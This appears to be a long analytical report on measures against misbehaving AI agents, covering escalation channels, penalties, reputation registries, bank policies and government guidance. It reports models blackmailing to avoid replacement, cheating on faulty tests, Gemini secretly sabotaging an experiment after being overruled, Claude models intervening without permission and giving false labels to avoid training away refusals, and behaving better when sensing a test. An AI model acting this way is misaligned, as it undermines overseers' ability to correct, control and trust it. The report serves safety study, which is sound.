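In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez used the blackmail scenario to test measures taken from human insider-risk practice. She drew on the "critical pathway", which describes how stress at work can push a vulnerable person towards causing harm. She also drew on "situational crime prevention", which changes the setting to make an offence harder, riskier, less rewarding or less tempting, for example by locking a drug cabinet.

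The main measure was an *escalation channel*, which let the agent report a concern to someone independent of the people it was in conflict with. Using it guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The experiment covered ten models and 66,600 samples. The rates below are averages across models and versions of the scenario.

| Measure | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.73% |
| Escalation channel | 1.21% |
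| Escalation channel and emailed compliance bulletins | 0.85% |

The channel prevented about 97% of the blackmail, and the bulletins prevented fewer than four further cases per thousand runs. The pause may explain much of the difference, because an agent facing replacement within hours could use the channel instead of blackmail to delay it. A company that copies the measure would have to honour the pause even when an agent's objection to being switched off is weak.

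Models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 used the affair as leverage even when their goal was safe and nobody was about to restrict them. Both stopped when given the channel, but they reported the affair more often when it involved the chief technology officer than when it involved the chief executive, whereas most models did the opposite. The outputs don't show whether this difference was harmless or whether the two models were trying to discredit someone who could threaten them later.

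The experiment used a single fictional scenario. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) notes that the experiment left open whether the channel would also work against reward hacking, and tests whether it does.

### Reporting a broken test

The 2026 experiment gave coding agents nine programming problems with faulty automated tests. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others relied on wrong data. Cheating meant writing in the expected answers instead of computing them, or editing the test files. Gomez ran each of the eight models, which came from five developers, 45 times under every condition.

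| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No measure | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against cheating | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% |

The channel worked far less well against cheating than against blackmail. Used alone, it barely outperformed a brief instruction, and the written policy outperformed both. The agents solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither, so the lower cheating rate didn't come from agents giving up.

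Gomez stresses the value of combining the two measures. After adjusting for differences between models and problems, the channel alone cut the odds of cheating by a factor of 2.1 and the policy alone by 4.1. If the two worked independently, together they would cut the odds by a factor of about 8.8. The measured factor was 9.2, so there is little sign that either made the other more effective at preventing cheating. The policy did increase use of the channel, from 16% of runs to 26%.

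It is also unclear how much of the channel's effect came from having somewhere to report, because the prompt that introduced the channel told agents that escalation "is always preferable to gaming the tests". An agent might have obeyed that sentence even if the channel had led nowhere. Gomez acknowledges this and suggests testing a neutral description.

The average again doesn't show how widely the models differed. With both measures in place, six models never cheated, while the two Gemini models cheated in 21% of their runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. The experiment left out six models that had rarely cheated in a preliminary test, so it provides little evidence on whether the measures help models that are already well behaved.

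Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault in the test. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning and code comments identified the fault in 38% of the runs where the channel was available, and in 48% when it also read the agents' reports. Across the whole experiment, agents expressed some concern about the tests in 44% of runs but mentioned it in their submitted answer in only 12%.

The retailer's agents could face a similar problem. Suppose the program that checks merged records wrongly rejects every name with an accent. An instance could remove the accents to get its work accepted, which would damage the records. Or it could report the fault, so that staff can correct the program for all fifty instances.

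### Changing the situation instead of judging the agent

An escalation channel is available to an agent on its first run, before anyone knows how it will behave. Lemieux and Abouzeid explain why this approach, situational prevention, transfers to AI better than most ideas from criminology. It assumes that somebody may offend and focuses on what makes the offence possible, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the offender's motives. Many other theories rely on emotions such as resentment, or on attachments to other people, and nobody can assume that an AI system has either.

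But the operator still needs to know something about the agent, because an escalation channel works only if the agent uses it, and the Gemini results suggest that not every model will. A locked export function stops every model. The retailer should therefore retest the channel on each new version of the model, and block the most harmful actions whether or not the channel works.

Blocking one action may also lead an agent to take another. In one run of a simulated town, agents that had used up a fixed allowance of intimidation turned to punching instead. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) conclude in *Guardrails Between Agents* that a rule has to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one.

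### When the reviewer says no

A channel for objections faces a harder test when the reviewer hears the agent's objection and rejects it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) created several such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study that drew on 14 models.

In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. It had objected twice to an experiment that it believed would stop another model from withdrawing its consent. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post messages. In 19 of 20 runs, Gemini interfered with the experiment anyway, and in 11 it hid what it had done. In the run described in most detail, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a success. The other 11 models tested hid an intervention only once between them, but many intervened openly without permission, including Claude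 Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 told a company's leaders that a safety result was misleading but at first accepted their decision to publish it. After a colleague resigned and the relevant files disappeared, the model tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model helped a nervous employee raise the matter publicly with researchers at other companies.

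Giving a model permission to decline a task also helps only partly. Lynch and colleagues showed models another AI's refusal to follow instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. They told the models that an accurate label would help to train such refusals away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label 82% of the time when it had to choose between two labels, and 27% of the time when it could also decline. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 86% to 4%. However, none of the Claude models gave the correct label when they could decline, so the option prevented many false answers but did not get the work done.

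The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the failure rates don't estimate everyday behaviour or fairly rank the models. The scenarios do suggest that when the retailer rejects an agent's objection, it should remove the instance's access before telling it the outcome. Otherwise the instance may have both a reason to work around the decision and the privileges to do so. Opexus should have done the same with Muneeb Akhter. Starting a new instance may not be enough, because Gemini began its session with only a short log and still picked up its earlier objections by reading old messages.

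### Can a penalty deter an agent?

Deterrence works by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain from misconduct. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could affect them. An agent designed to value its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one designed to value its freedom might resist being shut down.

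*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that a penalty can work without causing fear or pain, because an agent that pursues a goal may avoid whatever makes the goal harder to reach. This seems plausible for an agent that runs for months and could lose its budget or tools, but much less plausible for one of the retailer's instances, which ends when its task does.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested penalties in their simulated town. Its ten agents all ran on the same Grok model, chosen because Grok agents had been especially violent in an earlier simulation. The town's agents could punch, intimidate, steal and set fires. Any victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In five of the ten runs, the chance of proving a report matched police figures from New South Wales, Australia. In the other five, a signed log of every action proved all reports of real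 crimes.

The ten agents committed 272 crimes. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of them and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain.

This result is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because the penalties were too small. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. An agent that calculated perfectly would therefore have carried on. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points to outweigh the gain.

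A larger penalty might not have changed Anchor's behaviour either. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. In an earlier set of runs, agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement and at least 260 under each of two systems of penalties. When software blocked every criminal action, they committed none. The researchers designed the software themselves, but the result hardly depends on their judgement, because a blocked action can't take effect.

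### Incentives and instructions

An incentive changes what happens to the agent or its goal, while an instruction changes only what the agent reads. The two are easy to confuse in experiments. Hyland-Wood and colleagues told agents in the signed-log runs that a reported crime is "always proven", and told agents in the other runs only that it might be. They acknowledge that the signed log, the statement or both could have caused the fall from 28 crimes to 11. Separating the two effects would also require runs with only the log and runs with only the statement.

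An instance that lasts only one task never experiences a later penalty, so the threat of one can work only as an instruction and would have the same effect if it were false. The retailer might still find that "we audit every export" reduces forbidden exports, and the sentence takes almost no effort to add. But this would show only how one model version responds to the sentence, and the next version may ignore it. The pause in the blackmail experiment is closer to a real incentive because it would protect the agent's goal during the task, but the agent had only read about the pause when it had to choose.

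Some measures called sanctions don't require the agent to anticipate anything. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists lower scores for agents that are still learning and restricted access for agents in use. Restricting access prevents further harm directly, as revoking a credential does. Lower scores change the model itself, but possibly in the wrong way. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for writing down bad intentions, and the models kept misbehaving but hid their intentions.

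Agents can also abuse a system that penalizes agents based on reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. In their main test, half of the agents ran on a model trained on unrelated bad material, such as harmful advice and insecure code. A single report removed an agent from the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad material filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

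The system removed good agents about half as often when it scored each agent's reliability over time and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. It still caught as many bad agents. But this scoring needs a track record, which the retailer's instances lack. The retailer should therefore check the facts behind a report and never penalize an agent on a report alone. Almost all of the coding agents' reports were accurate, but those agents had no rivals to harm with false ones.

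Whoever judges the reports must also be independent. In another simulation by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, one of three organisations ran the platform and cheated. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports and none of the 42 complaints against its agents.

### What training does to a test

Anthropic has since trained its models to avoid the behaviour that the blackmail study found. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of doing this, mainly on the older Claude Sonnet 4. Before the training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

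The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a much larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. They then tried examples of an AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma, which brought the rate to about zero with one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set.

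Training on situations similar to the tests and training on advice gave equally good results on the original tests, but only training on advice improved results on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

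A score of zero on the blackmail test can therefore mean that a model behaves better in general or that it has learned how to act in this kind of story. The model may also score zero partly because it recognises the test. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test.

A small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) has the same ambiguity. The paper reports no blackmail in 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models, although a length limit cut off some answers. Each model had six runs of the blackmail scenario. By the arithmetic for clean records, six clean runs are consistent with a blackmail rate as high as 39%.

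The blackmail test has also become less useful for judging safeguards. In 2025, the blackmail rate without the escalation channel was 38.73%, so the test could show whether the channel reduced it. If a model never blackmails anyone in the scenario, the result would be the same whether or not the channel works. The test can still provide a warning, because a new model that fails such a well-known scenario probably has a serious problem. To learn whether a channel restrains the agent it is about to use, the retailer should test the agent with and without the channel in private scenarios that are drawn from its own work and that the developer hasn't trained on.

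## Reputation registries and agents from strangers

The retailer can test its own agents before giving them any access, but a bank can't do that with an agent that a customer sends. The agent uses the customer's login, and the bank may not know which company made it, which model it runs on, or even that it is an agent.

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, quotes him calling such access too risky for clients and the bank.

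### What JPMorgan blocks

A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank stops third-party agents that it detects using customers' credentials to access accounts. It still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which pass account data from banks to other companies' apps. Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses one such provider, Plaid, to see balances, transactions and investments. An agent with this access can tell a customer that the rent is due but cannot pay it, because it has no login. Most banks already allow such read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

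The security argument is strong. As at AWS, the agent inherits every privilege of the person whose login it uses, so an agent that only needs to read a balance can also empty the account. Mills reports that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's actions in an account, and one executive said their bank struggled to tell a customer's agent from one that had broken in. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

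JPMorgan also has a commercial reason to keep outside agents away from its customers' money. American current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average rate and as much as $500 elsewhere. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could move such deposits automatically and deprive banks of cheap money to lend. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own AI tool for moving customers' money between current accounts and higher-earning brokerage products.

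The head of Wells Fargo called Sløk's worry completely overblown, because customers can already switch to a better rate online in minutes. But many haven't bothered, and an agent would make the switch for them.

The commercial motive doesn't make the security argument a pretext. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reports that the assistants can place trades if the user approves them, but can't make payments or withdraw money. So even a bank that wants outside agents doesn't let them take money out. A bank would find it harder to justify, on security grounds alone, refusing to let an agent prepare a transfer that the customer then confirms in the bank's own app.

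None of these rules depends on how a particular agent has behaved. To admit some outside agents and refuse others, a bank would need a record it could trust, attached to a name the agent's operator couldn't simply discard.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out what happens when people can discard their names and register under new ones, as someone with a bad reputation could easily do on an auction site or in an online support group.

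In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. A fraction α of the players leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's history, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

Suppose that nobody can change names. The players can then agree to cooperate with everyone except those who broke the agreement in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, if still playing. With α at 0.1, the expected loss is 1.8, so cheating leaves the player worse off. If players can change names freely, the cheat takes a new one, everyone cooperates with the supposed newcomer, and the cheat avoids the loss.

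In theory, the players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. But in a large population somebody presses the wrong key by mistake in almost every period, so cooperation would soon collapse.

Making newcomers pay dues does work. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will be established themselves in the next period. A cheat who returns under a new name has to pay the dues again. When dues are being collected, the returning cheat loses 2 on meeting an established player, and 1 on meeting another newcomer, because an established player would have collected dues from that newcomer. With α at 0.1 and very few mistakes, nine in ten opponents are established players, so the average loss is 1.9. The cheat also has a 10% chance of leaving before the dues come up, which reduces the average loss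 to 1.71. The gain from cheating is 1, so established players have to collect dues about 58% of the time (1/1.71) to offset it.

Honest newcomers face this distrust too, and it lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5% when α is 0.1 and 11% when it is 0.2. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people make occasional mistakes. The loss grows as players come and go faster, which is a problem for AI agents.

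### What a name is worth

A simpler calculation shows how much a bad record can deter misconduct. Suppose a good name earns an operator 10 a period, and the operator values each period's earnings at 0.9 times those of the period before (a discount factor of 0.9). An operator who permanently loses the name from next period loses earnings worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 today. If a new name is free, the operator loses only what it has to pay as a newcomer.

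| How the system treats new names | Cost of abandoning the old name | Deters a theft worth 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can get one | 90 | Yes |
| They are free and trusted at once | 0 | No |
| They earn 4 instead of 10 for three periods | 14.6 | No |
| They earn nothing for eight periods | 51.3 | Yes |
| They cost 60 each, paid next period | 54 | Yes |

Eight periods without earnings would deter the thief, but they would also cost every honest newcomer 57% of what the name could ever earn.

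The figure of 90 holds only if the name keeps its value. Suppose there is a 30% chance each period that the model behind the name changes and customers disregard its old ratings. The discount factor then falls to 0.63, and even a name that nobody can replace is worth only 17. Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, since someone who knew could cheat in the last period without consequences. An operator who plans to switch models next month, and expects to start again with no ratings, could cheat in the same way before the switch.

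Friedman and Resnick also treat reputation only as a motive to behave well, not as evidence of ability. An agent may delete files by mistake even when its operator had every reason to prevent it. Charging more for a new name would do little to prevent such mistakes, except by making operators test more carefully.

### Entry fees and permanent names

Charging for names is the simplest remedy, and in principle it wastes nothing, because the fee only moves money from one party to another. But the same fee hurts some people more than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten periods on average and gain about 10 in total. For a poor player, a fee of 10 cancels the whole benefit of joining. For a wealthy player, the same fee feels like 0.1, far less than the 1 gained by cheating. A fee would have to be about 111 to deter the wealthy player, and no poor player would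 pay that.

They prefer to give each person one permanent name for each *arena*, meaning a particular community or market. People could still use ordinary names, but others would refuse to cooperate with anyone who did. A permanent name therefore works as a promise not to come back as somebody else. The arrangement needs an intermediary that knows who has already received a name, and encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which name each person uses. Friedman and Resnick explain the procedure with envelopes:

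1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a name before, and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter.
4. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to others as proof that the name is valid.

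The intermediary might still guess who is behind a new name if the name appears right after someone applies for one, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

A wrong or outdated record does more harm when the name attached to it is permanent. In Friedman and Resnick's model, punishment lasts one period, and then everyone cooperates with the offender again. A registry that barred an operator for life because a thief had once used its agent would be far harsher than deterrence requires.

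### Names for agents

If each AI agent gets one permanent name, an operator can get another name by starting another agent. The limit of one name has to apply to something the operator can't copy, such as a person or a company.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose three connected pieces of infrastructure. *Identity binding* links an agent or its actions to a person or company, as a licence plate links a car to a driver. *Certification* provides claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access, that others can check and the issuer can revoke. An *agent ID* identifies a particular instance and holds its certificates. They define an instance as a copy set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools, so it may last much longer than one of the retailer's database jobs.

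If an agent's model changes, identity binding still shows who is accountable for the agent. But a certificate about the agent's behaviour would describe a version that no longer exists, so somebody would have to revoke it and test the new version. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a company can benefit from tools for undoing an agent's actions even if nobody else adopts them.

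Meta is developing a standard called Poppy with Sierra, a customer-service AI company. Hong reports that it will cover how a personal agent identifies itself to a company and gets the customer's permission. This would help JPMorgan with agents that choose to identify themselves, but an agent that logs in with a customer's password without identifying itself looks like the customer. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, everyone distrusts people without a permanent name, but a bank can't distrust every login without an agent ID, because nearly all of its human customers would lack one.

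Chan and colleagues also suggest routing agents' traffic through a separate channel. The broker Charles Schwab plans something similar. According to 财联社, outside models will be able to look up balances and investment research through a controlled connection but not transfer money. Schwab can then set agents' privileges without knowing their history. Customers will keep giving agents their passwords, though, unless the channel is useful enough for them to prefer it.

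### Certificates between organisations

How much the parties can check depends partly on what rules they share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. The retailer's fifty instances belong to the first group. Agent Trust Infrastructure, which uses attestation checks to guard against unapproved changes to an agent, is designed for the second.

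In that system, an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, the half of a cryptographic key pair that others use to check its signature. Anyone can generate a new pair in moments, so the identifier alone is as easy to replace as any pseudonym. A certificate gives others a reason to trust it. Each organisation runs an authority that certifies its own agents, and the receiving organisation accepts certificates only from authorities in the federation, the group of organisations that have agreed to trust one another's certificates.

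Nguyen and Husain tested these checks in a simulation. When an attacker used a certificate from outside the federation, checking the key alone stopped only 56% of attempts, because the key was genuine. Adding the certificate check stopped all of them. When they simulated an attacker who had taken over a partner organisation, revoking that organisation's certificates raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%.

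The system keeps a signed log of the actions it allowed, with the identity and model behind each one. Members could use this log to build a record, but the system doesn't calculate a reputation score. Its main sanction falls on the organisation, whose name an agent can't easily replace. This gives the organisation a good reason to supervise its agents, but it also penalises agents that did nothing wrong. If one of the retailer's 50 instances misbehaved and a supplier revoked the retailer's authority, the other 49 would lose access too.

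Attestation detects when someone has swapped an agent's model without approval. But the agent's organisation writes the list of approved models, so it can replace a well-tested model with a cheaper one, update the list and still pass attestation. The supplier should check which model the certificate names and treat a new model as untested.

The certificates also don't settle how an organisation joins the federation. Nguyen and Husain's system starts after vetting. If membership requires only a registered company and a small fee, a dishonest operator expelled by the other members can register another company and rejoin.

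### ERC-8004 and the price of a rating

In an open environment there is no federation to join. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, describes the standard's three parts, which register agents' identities, collect feedback about them, and let them request independent verification of their work. The standard's contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, have been live since January 2026.

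An agent with bad ratings can register again under a new name, and an operator can create any number of fake reviewers to praise its agent. Using many fake identities like this is called a *Sybil attack*. Friedman and Resnick's model doesn't cover fake reviewers, because it sets aside the reliability of players' reports and assumes that everyone sees a true history of what each name did. They do mention that eBay users hesitated to leave negative comments for fear of getting one back.

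*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the registry publishes feedback but leaves scoring, and the defence against fake identities, to other services. For a score to be a usable signal of trust, each identity should have limited influence, each review should reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score should cost more than the manipulator stands to gain. The paper finds that the registry guarantees none of these conditions. The standard's designers expect services that rate the reviewers to emerge, but none exist yet.

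*AgentValve* cites measurements showing that practice falls far short of those conditions. Fewer than 2% of the reviews on three blockchains (Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain) come with either a link to a task or a stated proof of payment. Removing feedback from suspect reviewers leaves 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum with no feedback, 77.9% on BNB Chain and 86.8% on Base. Some of the remaining records may be fake, and some of the removed ones may be honest, since a real customer can forget to attach a receipt, but someone reading the ratings has little way to tell which are which.

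The median fee for posting such a record is $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB Chain. Suppose ten honest customers give an agent an average of 30 out of 100, and a service displays the plain average. The agent's operator can raise it to 90 with sixty fake reviews of 100, because (10 × 30 + 60 × 100)/70 = 90. The fees come to $3.30 on Ethereum and about 25 cents on BNB Chain.

*AgentValve* describes a network in which agents extend limited trust to one another. An attacker can't use fake identities to increase the amount of trust that honest agents extend to its group. For example, if ten honest agents each allow the group $5, it can draw at most $50, however many accounts it contains. However, an honest newcomer also starts with nothing until an established agent is willing to risk trusting it.

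ERC-8004 ratings attach to the registered identity, so an operator can presumably earn them with one model and then run another under the same name. Friedman and Resnick mention research on a similar problem, in which skilled sellers sell their good names to less skilled ones. In that research, names become less informative but keep some value. Changing an agent's model is easier than selling a name because it requires no sale or change of owner.

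| Proposal | What the record attaches to | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding (Chan and colleagues) | A person or company | It still shows who answers for the agent |
| Certificates of behaviour (Chan and colleagues) | An agent set up for one user | Somebody has to revoke them and test again |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | A key certified by the agent's organisation | The receiver refuses an unapproved change and accepts an approved one |
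| ERC-8004 | A registered identity | The old ratings presumably remain |

### Relying on the principal instead

If the agent's own record is so fragile, a company can look instead to the principal, who will still be there after the model is gone. Chan and colleagues argue that people will deal more readily with an agent if they know that a person or company is accountable for it, just as passengers accept rides from strangers whose identity a ridesharing company has checked.

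Identifying an agent's owner helps JPMorgan less than it would help most companies, because the bank already knows its customer. It doesn't have proof that the customer wanted a particular payment, or a settled answer to who pays if the customer didn't. By contrast, when an anonymous agent shops on the retailer's website, the retailer may not know whom to ask for the money.

A deposit can help with that. Suppose the retailer lets outside agents claim refunds for customers, a false claim earns $50, and the retailer can prove half of the false claims. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain, so the deposit must be more than $100. An honest operator loses only the interest on that money, which at 4% is $4 a year, much less than a $100 fee.

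However, one deposit doesn't cover fifty instances of an agent. An operator who deposits $100 could have fifty instances each make a false claim in the same minute, collect $2,500 in total and abandon the deposit. As with spending, the retailer should limit the instances' combined claims until someone has checked them. Friedman and Resnick also point out that a deposit, unlike an entry fee, needs an authority to decide when the owner has forfeited it. If the retailer decides this and keeps the money, it has a reason to find fault.

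With insurance, the insurer estimates the risk, but it has just as little evidence. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.1%. If a failure costs $500, a fair premium could be anywhere from zero to 50 cents a run, and a cautious insurer will charge close to 50 cents. The premium is then another form of newcomers' dues, which the operator pays again whenever a new model makes the old evidence less relevant. Friedman and Resnick add that insured people take less care. Making the operator pay the first part of any loss would preserve some of the incentive to be careful.

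Legal liability requires no advance payment, but in the United States it is unsettled. 财联社 reports that no federal law fully divides responsibility among an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and its user. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon says customers who give an agent access to their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) takes this as a sign that JPMorgan will pass losses on to customers, though it relies on a social media post about his remarks. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developers should answer for their products and AI laboratories should get no immunity.

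Each party controls a different part of the risk. The customer decides whether to hand over a password but can't judge how well the agent resists a malicious web page. The developer can test for that, and the bank can cap transfers. Putting the whole loss on customers would discourage them from sharing passwords carelessly, but it would give developers and banks less reason to reduce the risks that only they control. Liability also requires someone who can pay. A retailer can't collect from an untraceable operator abroad, but it can collect from a deposit it already holds.

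### Privacy and the cost to newcomers

All of these measures work better the more they reveal. An ERC-8004 review with a proof of payment and a link to the task would be far harder to fake, but on a public ledger it might also show competitors which supplier a company hired and for what. Identity binding need not reveal as much. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it only to authorised parties, such as for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

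Choosing an arena is harder for agents than for the people Friedman and Resnick considered. They warn that a single name across the internet would connect activities that people want to keep apart, such as selling children's toys and selling sex toys. A personal agent may shop, read medical letters and apply for a mortgage in one afternoon. If it used one identifier for all of this, the companies it dealt with could combine their records into a detailed account of its owner's life. Separate permanent names for banking, shopping and health would be better, even though the agent's record at a bank would then not show a fraud at a shop.

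Newcomers also bear much of the cost. A start-up with a safer product may not be able to afford the deposits, insurance and certification that a large developer can buy for a new agent. The bank's own assistant avoids most of these requirements because the bank built it and can inspect it. Schwab, which is restricting outside agents, is also promoting its own assistant, Charley.

Letting newcomers start with small, low-risk tasks would be gentler than charging them dues. Friedman and Resnick conclude that slow starts are less efficient, because dues benefit the established players while small transactions create less value. But their model covers only incentives. A slow start also produces evidence about the agent's mistakes and limits the damage in the meantime, so it is probably better for agents than their result suggests. It doesn't protect against an operator who behaves well on $5 orders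 so they can cheat on a $5,000 one.

The retailer could let any customer's agent search its catalogue and place prepaid orders to an address already in the account. The customer would have to confirm any change of address or refund to a new card in the retailer's own app, however many good reviews the agent had.

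## Government guidance on privileges for AI agents

Banks and retailers have been writing their own rules for agents, and in 2026 governments began to offer advice. The most detailed guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

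### Low-risk tasks only

The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

Read strictly, this rules out the retailer's database job, because customers' names and addresses are sensitive. The retailer could give the agent a copy without the payment details and have ordinary software apply the merges that staff approve. But the agent would still have to read names and addresses to find duplicates.

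Many organisations already use agents for riskier work than the agencies recommend. The agencies begin by noting that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, and most of their examples involve payments, customer accounts or security updates. Much of their detailed advice is therefore for such organisations.

### A procurement agent with too much access

In one example, a company wants an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output without checking it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent using permissions it was given.

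This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and a track record would have made it worse. The agent may have handled every purchase correctly until the attack, which is why the other agents had stopped checking.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles. The company would regularly compare the registry with the agents running, and its systems would refuse any agent or key not listed. This would keep out an impostor or a forgotten test agent, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the procurement agent was in the registry. A separate identity would at least help investigators work out which payments to reverse.

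Splitting the job into separate roles would protect the company more. The agencies name three roles, "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", without defining them. Presumably the orchestrator plans the work, the reader gathers information and the actuator makes changes. The company's reader would open suppliers' emails, and its actuator would make payments without seeing any emails. Because the reader couldn't make payments, an attacker who controlled one of its tools couldn't send one directly. They could still change what the reader passes on, for example by substituting their own bank account number for a supplier's. The actuator should therefore take account numbers only from the company's own supplier records.

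The agencies suggest that other agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. How much the other agents' approval helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies advise sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them.

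The amount of money an action moves is a poor guide to its stakes. Changing a supplier's account number moves no money and takes seconds to undo, but if the new account belongs to a thief, the company's next monthly payment of, say, $40,000 goes to the thief. An employee asked to approve that payment would see a familiar name and the usual amount. The company should therefore treat a change of account number as high-stakes and have a person confirm it with the supplier.

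The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. If the payment system checked for a matching purchase order before each payment, it would reject a payment to an invented supplier but still pay an inflated order that somebody had already approved.

Finally, the agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent begins with few permissions and gains more as it proves reliable. The procurement agent might draft orders for a month, then approve those under $500, then larger ones. An attack in the first month would do little damage, but one in the last phase could do as much as in the original example.

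### Advice that needs a history

Some of these measures depend on an agent's past conduct, and others work on its first day.

| Advice | Needs a history? | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scores for agents | Yes | The agencies give no rule |
| Widening autonomy in phases | Yes | The evidence describes the old model |
| Alarms based on an agent's usual behaviour | Yes | They may sound for harmless changes or miss harmful ones |
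| Narrow permissions | No | They still apply |
| A check before each privileged action | No | It still applies |
| Isolation from other systems, with no power to edit logs | No | It still applies |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | No | It still applies |
| Attestation | No | It should flag the change, if it covers the model |

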